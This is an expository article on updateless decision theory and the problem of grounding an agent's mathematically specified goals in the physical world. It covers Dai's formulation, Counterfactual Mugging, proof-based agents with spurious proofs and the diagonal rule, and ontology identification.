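# Specifying goals about the outside world for updateless agents

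## What does an updateless agent want, formally?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of how a rational agent should choose. Wei Dai first described it in 2009 on the discussion forum LessWrong. Under most theories of choice, an agent learns what it can about its situation and then picks the best action. An updateless agent instead uses its initial beliefs to pick the best complete plan for responding to anything it might observe, then carries out the part that fits what it does observe.

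In Dai's version, the agent reasons entirely about mathematics. It treats a possible universe as a program and itself as a computation inside that program, and it prefers some executions of the program to others. Its goal is therefore also mathematical. But the people who might build such an agent want things like paperclips or healthy children, and nobody knows which mathematical object the universe is, let alone which parts of that object are the children. The grounding problem is how to make the symbols in the goal refer to the intended things without knowing the universe's basic structure.

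### Utility, expected utility and policies

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the action's expected utility. If utility equals money, a bet that pays $10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 3, so the agent should take it over a sure $2.

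A policy maps every possible input to an output. An agent with two possible inputs and two possible outputs has four policies; with ten inputs it has 1,024. Choosing a policy beforehand usually gives the same result as seeing the input first and then choosing an action, but not when something in the world depends on what the agent *would* do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a blackmailer who can predict the agent perfectly and has a computer virus that would cost the agent $150 million. Only a payment of $100 million stops the virus, and the blackmailer releases it only when confident of being paid. An agent that decides after the virus is out will pay, because paying costs less than the damage, and the blackmailer releases the virus because it predicts this. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the blackmailer never releases the virus.

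An agent also loses nothing by choosing policies. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it can always adopt the policy of reacting to its observations in the ordinary way, whereas an agent that conditions on its observations cannot always imitate one that chooses policies. LessWrong's reference article *updateless decision theory* defines the optimal agent as the one whose policy is best according to its prior beliefs.

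### Dai's construction

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) starts from the position of the decision algorithm. The algorithm has its source code, S, and a string of bits, X, that holds all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output string, Y. Dai asked what follows from S returning Y, rather than some other string, Z, on input X.

At first he looked for the answer in abstract computation alone. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will receive Y, and someone who knows the text of that program can trace the difference between Y and Z through all its later steps. These are the computational consequences of the choice. A wider class, the logical consequences, takes in programs that never call S. A program might instead call S′, a different piece of code that always returns the same output as S, or one that always returns the first bit of S's output. Whatever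 S returns then settles what S′ returns, and the rest of that program's run depends on it. (Later versions of the agent find such consequences by searching for proofs.)

Dai proposed treating the physical universe as one more program that calls S or, if no program can compute the universe, as a mathematical object that contains S. Such a program is called a world-program, and the full record of its run is its execution history. Preferences about the universe then become preferences about the world-program's execution history. When the agent receives X, it finds every place where the world-program calls S on X, then returns the output that leads to the execution history it prefers most.

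The agent does not know which program its universe is, so Dai gave it a list of programs that it cares about, P1, P2, P3, and so on, and a single utility function U. This function takes a vector of histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where Ei is the history of Pi, and returns one number that scores all the histories together.

What is still missing is a way to tell which histories go with which output. The agent cannot simply work this out, because the programs may be enormous and because they contain the agent's own unfinished calculation. Dai filled the hole with a placeholder, a "mathematical intuition" that somehow supplies beliefs about logical facts the agent cannot yet prove. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short note from 2011, wrote the resulting algorithm out in full. The mathematical intuition is a function M(X, Y, E). It returns the probability that the programs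 would have the histories in the vector E if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For any fixed X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. The expected utility of output Y is then

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over all vectors E,

and the algorithm returns the Y for which this sum is largest. Dai regarded even the use of expected utility here as provisional, since nobody had shown that it is the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

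The utility function in this formula differs from what people usually mean by utility, which is a score for their own future, where more chocolate for them is better. A commenter under *Subjective anticipation as a decision process*, a LessWrong post on how to reason about being copied, observed that UDT requires a ranking of futures of the entire universe. The agent has to decide, for instance, whether things are better or worse if an extra copy of itself exists and eats slightly worse chocolate.

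Dai's reason for scoring whole histories appears in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, also from 2009, which describes a game in which someone copies you in your sleep. You and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, button B gives them vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works, so you both press C. The outcome "I get vaccine A" has no utility of its own, because its value depends on what the other one gets, so utility can only be assigned to the outcome for the whole world.

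### Counterfactual Mugging

The standard test case for the theory comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) by Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Omega now tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for the money. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss, the expected value of being willing to pay is −$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950.

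Dai turned the story into a world-program with the coin as its argument. In his version, Omega asks for money on heads, the reverse of Nesov's. The agent's balance starts at 100. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts 100 if S answers "give $100". On tails, it calls a prediction routine instead of S. The routine works out what S would have answered on heads, and the program adds 10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". The goal is half the final balance on heads plus half that on tails. If the prediction is always right, the results are as follows.

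| Policy on input "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The gap between the two averages is Nesov's 4,950. An agent that updates in the usual way would strike out the tails column on seeing heads, compare 0 with 100, and refuse. According to LessWrong, the two leading conventional theories, causal and evidential decision theory, both refuse at this point, though both would have agreed to pay if someone had asked them early enough. (For causal decision theory, early enough means before Omega makes the copy of the agent on which it bases its prediction.)

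Omega's predictions do not have to be perfect. Dai required only that paying make a prediction of payment more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". Let p be the probability that the routine predicts payment if S pays, and q the probability that it does so if S refuses. With Dai's numbers, paying is worth 50 + 5,000p on average and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000q, so paying is better whenever p exceeds q by more than one percentage point.

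The agent never sets the probability of tails to zero in this calculation, because Dai's algorithm has no updating step. If a program on the list never calls S with the input just received, and nothing in it depends logically on S's answer to that input, then the program runs the same way whatever the agent does and doesn't affect the comparison. The tails branch does affect the comparison, because the prediction routine makes the outcome there depend on S's answer on heads.

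Where no such connection exists, an updateless agent acts as if it learned from evidence in the ordinary way. Dai's second example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores its forecasts. The agent chooses the function from past draws to forecasts that has the highest average score over all orders of drawing. That function returns the number of red balls left divided by the total number of balls left, which is 0.5 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball is drawn, and 3/8 after two. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities.

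### Choosing the whole policy at once

The 2009 algorithm picks the best output for the input it has received. In 2010, Dai found a case where this does not produce a good policy, contrary to his earlier assumption. In this case, Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

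The copy that receives the input "1" has to judge what its choice of A would imply about the output of the same code on the input "2". If A here implies A there, then by symmetry B implies B, and neither choice earns anything. If A here instead implies B there, then A and B look equally good, and the agent breaks the tie somehow, say by choosing A. But copy 2 runs the same code and reasons the same way, so it also chooses A, and they earn nothing.

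Dai's repair, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first. In McAllister's notation, the agent computes for every policy f the sum

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where M(f, E) is now the probability of the histories E if the algorithm implements the whole policy f. It finds the best policy, f*, and only then looks at its input X and returns f*(X). In the copying game two of the four policies earn the money, "A on 1, B on 2" and the reverse. Both copies run the same search and break the tie the same way, so they land on the same policy and give different answers. Once the agent has found f*, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

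In a second case, from LessWrong, someone shows the agent the result of a coin toss and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on the other result. UDT1.1 always takes $20. The earlier version, UDT1, can end up with $10 if it treats its choice on the other result as already settled and its prior gives more than two-thirds probability to that choice being $10. Taking $10 then has the higher expected payoff.

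In principle, UDT1 could steer both copies correctly if its mathematical intuition expected "A on 1, B on 2" from the outset, so one could reply that it never had a fault. But all the coordination would then depend on the mathematical intuition, the one component that nobody has specified. UDT1.1 makes the coordination explicit, and it is the natural reading of "updateless" from here on.

### When one utility function splits into many

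A utility function over vectors of histories is very general, and most discussions use a simpler form in which each program has its own utility function and its own weight:

U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) = w1·u1(E1) + w2·u2(E2) + …

The Counterfactual Mugging goal has this form. It treats the heads run and the tails run as two programs and gives each a weight of one half. Dai wrote that for a goal to take this form, the agent's preferences about what happens in one program must not depend on what happens in another. The weights can then serve as a probability distribution over programs. Decision theorists call this condition Independence, and Dai explained it in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009). Suppose A and B could happen in one world, and C and D could happen in another. If you prefer A with C to B with C, you must also prefer A with D to B with D.

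An agent that cares about the total amount of chocolate in P1 and P2 meets the condition, and its goal looks like that of an agent that gives each world a 50% chance of being real. An agent that wants variety across worlds, with an apple in one and an orange in the other, does not meet it. This agent prefers an apple in P1 if P2 contains an orange, and an orange in P1 if P2 contains an apple. A weighted sum would have to score an apple in P1 both higher and lower than an orange in P1, which is impossible. Dai's general form can represent this agent by giving a high number to every vector with mixed fruit.

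Even where the split works, it is not unique. If we double the weight on P1 and halve every utility within P1, the agent behaves exactly as before. So a world-program's "probability" in this theory partly reflects how much the agent cares about what happens there. Observations do not change this probability, because the agent never updates. Its beliefs in the ordinary sense, which more thinking can correct, are about mathematical facts and are represented in the mathematical intuition M. To specify what an updateless agent wants, its designers have to specify the weights as well as the utilities.

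### Weights from program length

The programs can't all have equal weight because there are infinitely many of them, so the weights would either add up to infinity or all be zero. The usual solution is to give longer programs less weight, which relies on a few definitions from the theory of computation.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Programs are written in a fixed language, where each program is a string of bits and no valid program is the beginning of another. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because there are too few short programs to print most strings of that length. Fewer than one in a thousand of those strings has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

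The universal prior turns this into a probability distribution. Feed the computer random bits, one coin toss for each, until they make up a valid program. Any particular program of length L comes up with probability 2^−L. The universal prior of a string is the total probability of all the programs that print it. Suppose a toy language has just four valid programs:

| Program | Output | Probability |
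|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1111 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0110 | 1/4 |
| 110 | 1111 | 1/8 |
| 111 | 0000 | 1/8 |

In this language the string 1111 has complexity 1, 0110 has complexity 2 and 0000 has complexity 3. The prior gives 1111 a probability of 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, since two programs print it, and gives 0110 a probability of 1/4 and 0000 a probability of 1/8. In a realistic language some programs run forever and print nothing, so the probabilities add up to less than 1, but one can rescale them.

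No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, or the universal prior exactly, so an agent whose goal uses them must rely on estimates. Both also depend on the choice of programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator from one to the other, but 100 extra bits already cut a weight by a factor of about 10^30. The effect of this choice fades for a forecaster as data comes in, but an updateless agent never revises its weights, so the choice of language is a permanent part of its goal.

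### The translation that Dai left open

Dai wanted the theory to work in the widest setting he could think of. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Dai suggested taking this as the default case, because nobody can rule it out and because people might care about mathematical structures directly. The agent would then have preferences over all of mathematics and would "optimize" the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about.

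This account leaves open where the preferences come from. In the Counterfactual Mugging program, the goal is easy to write down because Dai wrote the world himself and included a variable called AI_balance. A program representing the physical universe would have no such labels. Dai said that choosing well among a program's runs serves people's wishes about the universe only if someone has first translated those wishes faithfully into preferences about the program. He called this translation "a second major open problem", the first being reasoning under mathematical uncertainty.

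## How can a goal written as mathematics change anything outside the agent?

Whatever translation people eventually find will produce a piece of mathematics, and it is not obvious that an agent can affect a piece of mathematics. If a program takes no input, its code alone determines the value it returns. If the universe is such a program, and the agent's goal is for it to return a high number, the agent seems to have nothing left to decide.

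*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the difficulty with two characters. Alexei can act on his universe from outside and observe the result. Emmy is part of her universe, so when she acts on it, the universe is acting on itself, and it is unclear what it means for her to choose.

### A part that controls the whole

Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, gave a small model in which choosing has a meaning. The model consists of two programs that take no input. The first, agent(), returns a whole number that stands for an action. The second, world(), calls agent() and returns a utility. The agent can read the source code of both programs, so it can be unsure only of mathematics that it has not yet worked out.

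His example is Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. You face two closed boxes and may take either the large box alone or both. The small box always holds $1,000. A perfect predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and has otherwise left it empty. Let action 1 be taking the large box alone and action 2 be taking both. The program is then:

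```
world():
    small = 1000
    large = 0 if agent() = 2, otherwise 1000000
    return large + (small if agent() = 2, otherwise 0)
```

It calls agent() twice, once to fill the large box and once to carry out the choice.

The agent searches, up to a fixed length, for proofs of statements of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u". When the search ends, it picks the statement with the largest u and returns the a that goes with it. Here it soon finds two, because both follow from the text of world() whatever the code of agent() looks like:

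- agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000
- agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000

It returns 1, and world() returns 1,000,000.

Since agent() returns a single number, only one of these statements can have a true premise. "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so an implication with a false premise is always true. If the agent returns 1, then "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000" is true, and so is "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000,000". One might worry that the agent could just as well have proved the second implication and acted on it.

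Slepnev argues that the agent can't prove two different results for the same action unless the axioms it reasons from (usually the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers) lead to a falsehood. Suppose it proved two different results for action 2. Together, the proofs would show that agent() = 2 leads to a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could also prove that action 2 yields an arbitrarily large sum, and it would choose action 2 for that reason. But it would also have proved that it does not return 2, which would be false. If the axioms never lead to a falsehood, and the search is long enough to complete these steps, the agent finds exactly one result for each action. It then takes the action with the best result, which makes the premise of that statement true, and therefore its conclusion too.

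The agent can't follow this argument to the end itself. If it could, it would conclude that it does not return 2, and the trouble would start again. A reader of the post worked out what stops it: the argument assumes that the axioms are consistent, and the agent cannot prove that. (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof for any consistent system of this kind.)

The model leaves some questions about "could" unanswered. Another reader observed that the argument guarantees only the result of the chosen action. Under this argument, the claim that the agent *would* have received $1,000 by taking both boxes means only that the search found a theorem to that effect. Slepnev limited the method to an agent's reasoning about its own choices, and wrote that it will fail if one agent uses it to reason about what a different agent could do.

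### Working out what depends on the agent

In an ordinary control problem, an equation gives the result as a function of some setting, and the solver looks for the best setting. The program world() has no settings, but one could create a setting by replacing each call to agent() with a constant, then run the program once for each constant and keep the constant that gives the best result. This works for Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, and he admitted that his proof search adds little there.

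Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, showed where the shortcut goes wrong. In his variant the predictor runs agent2(), which, like Dai's S′, has different code but always returns the same output as the agent. The world-program now calls agent() only once, at the moment of choice. A solver who varies that one call and leaves everything else alone sees this table:

| Prediction | Take the large box | Take both |
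|---|---|---|
| Large box only | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in either row, so this solver takes both. Then agent2() also returns 2, and the solver gets $1,000. An agent that proves agent2() = agent() can rule out every cell except the top left and bottom right, so it takes only the large box.

Nesov concluded that a problem statement should not specify how the outcome depends on the action, even to help the agent. If the agent is given a function world3(action), it may treat that argument as its only influence on the world. It should instead substitute its own code for the argument, disregard where it made the substitution, and work out the dependence from the resulting constant program. The agent's code need not even appear in that program. For example, the world might contain agent1() and agent2() while the agent knows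 itself as agent3(). If it can prove that all three return the same number, it decides in the same way.

There is also no single correct way to turn a constant program U back into a function U′ of the agent's action. In the comments under *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), Slepnev gave two bad conversions. One U′ ignores its argument and repeats the code of U. Another replaces one copy of the agent with the argument but misses a second copy whose code is slightly different. An agent that uses the second conversion will betray an equivalent agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

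Nesov calls a proved statement of the form "if my action is X, then utility is Y" a moral argument, because proving it can justify an action. In his account of control, an agent normally can't find out whether a statement about its own decision, such as "agent() = 1", is true, but it can make the statement true or false by deciding. Through moral arguments, the agent also determines whatever follows logically from its decision. He named this ambient control, since the agent exercises it from no particular place. Part of the agent's task is to discover where its decision has effects.

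On this account, the million dollars are in the large box because of the agent's decision, although the predictor filled the box earlier. Nate Soares, in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, makes this claim less odd by distinguishing a person from their decision procedure. The predictor needed to reproduce only the person's way of deciding a simple problem, not the whole person with all their experiences, so the procedure had an instance in the past. Soares therefore doubts that he, as a whole person, controls the past, but he thinks that his decision procedure controls what comes after each of its instances.

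### Proofs that make themselves true

Slepnev's argument assumed that the search runs long enough. An agent that stops too early can go badly wrong, as Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, showed with Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent's proof system happens to list these two theorems first:

- agent() = 1 implies world() = 0
- agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000

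The agent acts on them and takes both boxes. The premise of the first statement is now false, so the statement is true and its proof is valid. The proof is called spurious because its claim about an action's result holds only when the agent does not take that action.

Such proofs always exist. The output of a program that halts can be proved by writing out its run step by step, so for each action the agent rejects, there is a proof that the agent does not take it. Any claim about the rejected action's result follows from that proof. The agent is safe only if it decides before it reaches one. In Slepnev's first model, a spurious proof is harmless if the search also reaches the natural proof about the same action, because the two together trigger the contradiction described above. But somebody then has to choose the length of the search, and the world-program alone does not determine a suitable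 length.

Slepnev later built a case in which the agent acts on a spurious proof, and he credited Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. A separate program, Q, gives the agent a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action; otherwise it solves the problem itself. Let X be the statement "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". Q searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X.

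If X has a proof, Q will find it, and the agent will take action 1 and get 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. So if X is provable, X is true, and the proof system can verify this reasoning. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system proves "if X is provable, then X", it also proves X. So X is provable, Q finds the proof, and the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10. The usual theorem assumes unlimited resources for writing and checking proofs, but Critch (2016) proved a version for reasoners with limited memory and speed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

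In this example Q searches only for the harmful proof. A comment under *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher* identified this selectiveness as the cause of the problem, since an ordinary search would also accept the natural proof. But an ordinary search can become selective by accident. If the branch that yields 10 first runs a long calculation, the natural proof gets longer because it has to follow the calculation, while the spurious proof doesn't involve that branch and stays short. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then stop at the wrong action.

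The problem also affects Dai's mathematical intuition, the unspecified source of beliefs about unproved mathematics. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. A module could assign 99% probability to "action 1 implies 1" and 99% to "action 2 implies 5". The agent would then take action 2, making both statements true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1. So rewarding the module for assigning high probability to true statements doesn't make it safe to rely on. Slepnev replied that the difference between what is true and what is provable seemed to be "the heart of decision theory".

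### The diagonal rule

Nesov took a remedy from the proof that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will halt. Given any supposed universal predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite. An agent can use the same trick against its own proof system. Under the diagonal rule, an agent that proves it will not take some action immediately takes that action. (Slepnev called this playing chicken with the universe.)

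If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the agent never applies the rule. A proof that it won't take action 1 would make it take action 1, so the system would have proved a falsehood. Therefore no such proof exists within the range the rule covers, and without one the agent can't derive absurd results from action 1.

The neatest version gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device, impossible to build, that reports at once whether the system proves a given statement. The agent first checks every action against the diagonal rule. It then finds the utility the system proves for each action and takes the action with the highest. In Newcomb's problem, the system proves a utility of 1,000,000 for action 1 from the text of world() alone. If it also proved a utility of 42 for action 1, it would prove that the agent does not take action 1. Under the diagonal rule, the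 agent would then take it, and the system would be unsound. So the intended results are the only provable ones, and the agent takes the large box. This version also clearly defines "the best action" as the one that the proof system shows to be best, if there is one.

Without an oracle, the agent can guard only against proofs up to some length. Nesov calculated that if the natural proofs have length L or less, a spurious proof of similar length combines with a natural one to refute the action in a little more than 2L. An agent that checks for refutations up to that length won't encounter a spurious proof before it decides, but this requires knowing L in advance. A commenter added that the length limit on this check is part of the agent's code and could change how long proofs about the agent are. Nesov agreed that it could, but answered that an upper bound on L would be enough.

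The agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits* does not need to know L in advance. It stops at the first proof it finds for each action, sets L to the length of the longest of these proofs, and then looks for refutations up to a far greater length, such as 10^L. Any proof contains the statement it proves, which includes the text of the world-program, so L is likely to exceed the length of that program. In simple problems, 10^L steps are then more than enough to find the natural proof and expose a spurious one. Slepnev expected this agent to fail wherever the spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than the natural ones.

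Philosophers had already studied the circularity that the diagonal rule breaks. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, analysed two paradoxes of self-reference in choice and proposed a principle of acyclicity, similar to the principles that Russell and others adopted against logical paradoxes. This principle has consequences for what choosers may predict about their own choices. The diagonal rule instead prevents the agent's own proof system from predicting its choice in time.

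An agent can reason about the effects of its decision even when it can't predict the decision itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent may be unable to prove "I cooperate" but able to prove "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates", and it needs only the second proof to cooperate. Nesov suggested that controlling an event may mean being able to predict it given one's own decision, but not outright.

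By this standard, an agent can lose control by knowing too much. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is weak and the agent is powerful enough to simulate it. The agent works out what is in the large box before deciding, then takes both boxes because the contents no longer seem to depend on its choice. The predictor therefore has to predict that the agent will take both, and the large box is empty. Nesov sketched a fix in which the agent uses the diagonal rule to avoid working out the prediction too early, but he left proving that it works as an open problem.

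### From programs to definitions

This method doesn't require the world to be a program, because the agent only proves things about the world and never runs it. Later in 2010, Nesov rebuilt the model on that basis. The agent reasons in a standard mathematical theory, such as Peano arithmetic or set theory, with added symbols A for its actual action and U for the actual utility, each defined by axioms. A's definition normally comes from the agent's code. U's definition may be a program, but it can be any set of axioms that determines a value, so the agent can in principle influence objects that no program computes.

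Nesov called the definition of U the agent's preference. It can also be called a utility definition. It is a mathematical expression with no free variables that fixes the number the agent tries to make large. In Newcomb's problem, the utility definition is the text of world().

Whether the agent can affect a value depends on how the value is defined, not only on what it is. If the agent takes the large box, world() returns 1,000,000, and so does a program with the single line "return 1000000". The agent can prove that the result of world() depends on its decision, but the one-line program returns the same result whatever the agent does. For the same reason, the agent can't control a prize that it wins only if its source code, read as a number, is prime.

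The agent has to derive its utility function from the definitions of its action A and its utility U. Nesov uses "utility function" to mean a function F from actions to utilities, whereas Dai's utility function scores execution histories. The agent must be able to prove that F(A) = U and, for each possible action X, to prove a definite value for F(X). In Newcomb's problem, F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. The second requirement rules out the useless function that equals U for every action, since the agent can't work out its value. Only one function meets both requirements. If F and G both met them but differed at some action X, then A = X would imply two different values of U, and the agent could prove that it does not take X.

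People who specify such a goal therefore don't have to rate the outcomes of untaken actions, or even describe them. They define a single number and the agent works out the alternatives, but the definition has to include everything they want.

Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, reduced the scheme to two sentences of Peano arithmetic. Someone asks the agent whether it would like some chocolate. Sentence A is true if the agent answers yes, and sentence U is true if it gets the chocolate:

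- U: "A is true."
- A: "Peano arithmetic proves that A implies U."

The two sentences can mention each other because of a standard theorem, the diagonal lemma. Since U is equivalent to A, "A implies U" is provable. So A is true, the agent says yes, and it gets the chocolate. If the offer is reversed, U is true exactly when A is false. If arithmetic then proved "A implies U", it would prove that A implies its own negation, and hence that A is false. But that proof would also make A provable. So if arithmetic is consistent, it doesn't prove "A implies U". A is therefore false, the agent says no, and it gets the chocolate again.

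Slepnev handled chance by adding more sentences. In his example, a driver has to go straight on at one intersection and exit at the next, but the two look identical and the driver can't remember which is which. The driver may toss a coin at each. Two sentences specify the policy, one for heads and one for tails, and four more state whether the driver gets home under each sequence of two tosses. The agent looks first for a policy that provably succeeds under all four sequences, then for one that provably succeeds under three, and so on. The best policy it can find is to go straight on for one face of the coin and exit for the other, which succeeds under one sequence.

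### Does such an agent care about the actual world?

McAllister, who wrote out Dai's algorithm in full, asked in a LessWrong post whether an agent cares about reality if its whole goal is the definition of a number. People usually picture an updateless agent as caring about every possible world in proportion to its weight in the prior. Without changing the algorithm, McAllister instead pictured one actual world and an agent that cares about one small fact in it, namely whether its present act maximises a fixed function that its builders gave it. He compared the agent to a deontologist, who judges acts by whether they are right in themselves and not by their results.

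An agent that has just paid $100 in Counterfactual Mugging is usually pictured as content because it receives $10,000 in the other world. McAllister instead pictures an agent that regards that world as impossible once it has seen the coin, and is content because it did the right thing. A builder who will receive the winnings has reason to want such an agent, but the agent itself doesn't care what follows from its act. McAllister then imagines Omega asking for utility instead of dollars. The agent can't give up any utility, because whatever it does will turn out to have maximised the only thing it values.

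Nesov objected that the picture fits only agents whose goal splits into a weight and a separate utility function for each world, and McAllister accepted the correction. Another reply was that no decision algorithm can care about the actual world, because it can care only about things its mind can access. It can instead use a description of possible worlds in which to interpret its observations. McAllister answered that the agent is a running instance of an algorithm rather than an abstract algorithm, that the same is true of the universe, and that not every algorithm runs. The two sides did not reach agreement.

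Their disagreement does not affect what the agent does, because both sides keep the same formulas, but it does reveal a risk for the builders. The agent raises U wherever its decision affects U, and no step in the procedure checks the definition of U against the world the machine is in. If the builders have defined the wrong program, the agent will optimize for that program just as strongly.

### How the agent finds itself

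Even with the right program, the agent has to discover where in that program its decisions have effects. Slepnev illustrated the task with a world-program that is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to one fixed rule. Somewhere in the grid, patterns of cells make up a computer, which runs an operating system, which runs the agent. The agent has to find that place without a label marking it and without knowing what a transistor is.

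The agent knows its own program, in whatever high-level language its builders used. (A technique called quining gives a program access to its own text.) It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if this program maps inputs to outputs in such a way, then the automaton behaves in such a way". To prove one, it may notice that some events in the grid can stand for the program's inputs and others for its outputs, and that the output events provably depend on the input events in the same way that the program's outputs depend on its inputs. In effect, the agent discovers its transistors as a step in a proof about utility, so it needs no separate rule to link physical events to its observations. If the grid contains several computers that run the same program, the agent can find them all and choose a policy that coordinates them, as in Dai's game with the numbered copies.

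Proofs about a whole universe would be hopelessly long, and Slepnev called even his toy model completely impractical. How an agent might reason when proofs are infeasible is a separate problem. The method also depends on the agent having an exact description of itself. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that people can locate themselves in a rough model of the world without one, and wondered whether a machine could too. Slepnev thought this would be useful but said nobody knew how to do it mathematically.

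The agent can recognise itself in the grid because it starts with its own complete text. As Slepnev noted, nobody has such a text for a paperclip. People know how they perceive paperclips, but not how paperclips are represented at the basic level of reality.

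## Why is it hard to name a paperclip in such a goal?

Suppose the agent's builders want paperclips. They can't define the agent's utility as "the number of paperclips in the universe", because neither "paperclip" nor "the universe" is a mathematical term. They can replace "the universe" with Dai's weighted list of world-programs, but they then need a rule that takes the execution history of any program on the list and returns the number of paperclips in it. The grounding problem is to find such a rule before anyone knows which program is the real universe.

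Philosophers use similar names for two other topics. Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990) is the question of how symbols inside a machine can have meaning for the machine, and not only for the people who read them. Metaphysical grounding is the relation between a fact and the more basic facts that make it hold, as when an arrangement of iron atoms makes it true that a paperclip is on the desk.

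The builders may not know what paperclips ultimately consist of. Iron nuclei consist of protons and neutrons, which consist of quarks, and there may be something below quarks. Even if the builders knew the physics perfectly, they might not know how a given program encodes it. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, calls these two problems the unknown substrate and the unknown representation.

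### One expression in three universes

Take a classical universe first, in which every particle has a definite position. At each step, its program prints a list of entries of the form (type, x, y, z). A one-gram iron paperclip contains roughly 10^22 atoms, spaced about a quarter of a nanometre apart. The builders might write:

N(E) is the number of sets of entries in the last state of E in which every entry has the type "iron" and the positions together fill a wire bent into the shape of a paperclip.

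Inequalities between coordinates can replace the words about shape, so N is defined mathematically and has a definite value for every history of this kind.

A quantum program has no such list. Its state is a wave function ψ, which assigns a complex number to every possible arrangement x of all the particles at once. As it stands, N has nothing to count. Builders who know quantum mechanics can repair it by applying N to each arrangement, multiplying by the arrangement's weight |ψ(x)|², and adding up the results:

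N′(ψ) = Σ |ψ(x)|² · N(x), summed over all arrangements x.

N′ counts a paperclip that is present in half of the total weight as half a paperclip. Another rule might count it only if it is present in at least 99% of the weight. The meaning of "paperclip" doesn't determine which rule is right, and the classical universe didn't require a choice between them. N′ also works only if the program stores ψ in terms of positions. If a different program stored the same physical state in terms of momenta, N′ would treat the momenta as positions and return a meaningless number. The type "iron" also needs to be redefined if the model contains only electrons and quarks.

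A cellular automaton has only cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, with no particles, nanometres or iron. If our physics arose from such a grid, a paperclip would be a large, changing pattern of cells. Specifying that pattern would require working out how atoms arise from the automaton's rule. The quantum repair was possible because physicists already know how wave functions relate to iron, but they have no such theory for an arbitrary grid.

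The builders could let N return 0 in universes where it does not apply, but the agent would then ignore those universes. Say the classical universe has a weight of 0.001 and the other two share the rest. A policy that makes one paperclip in the classical universe would score 0.001, while a policy that makes none there but 10^30 real paperclips in each of the others would score 0.

### The missing link between experience and physics

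Bensinger (2013) argued in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* that an agent needs hypotheses about how its experiences relate to physical events. His imaginary agent, Cai, sees a sequence of colours and believes it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid. On one hypothesis, black tiles look cyan to Cai, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. On another, a grey tile to the north also looks cyan. The second link between tiles and colours is more complicated, but it allows simpler laws for the grid. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen but predict different future colours, so Cai has to weigh such links as well as laws of physics.

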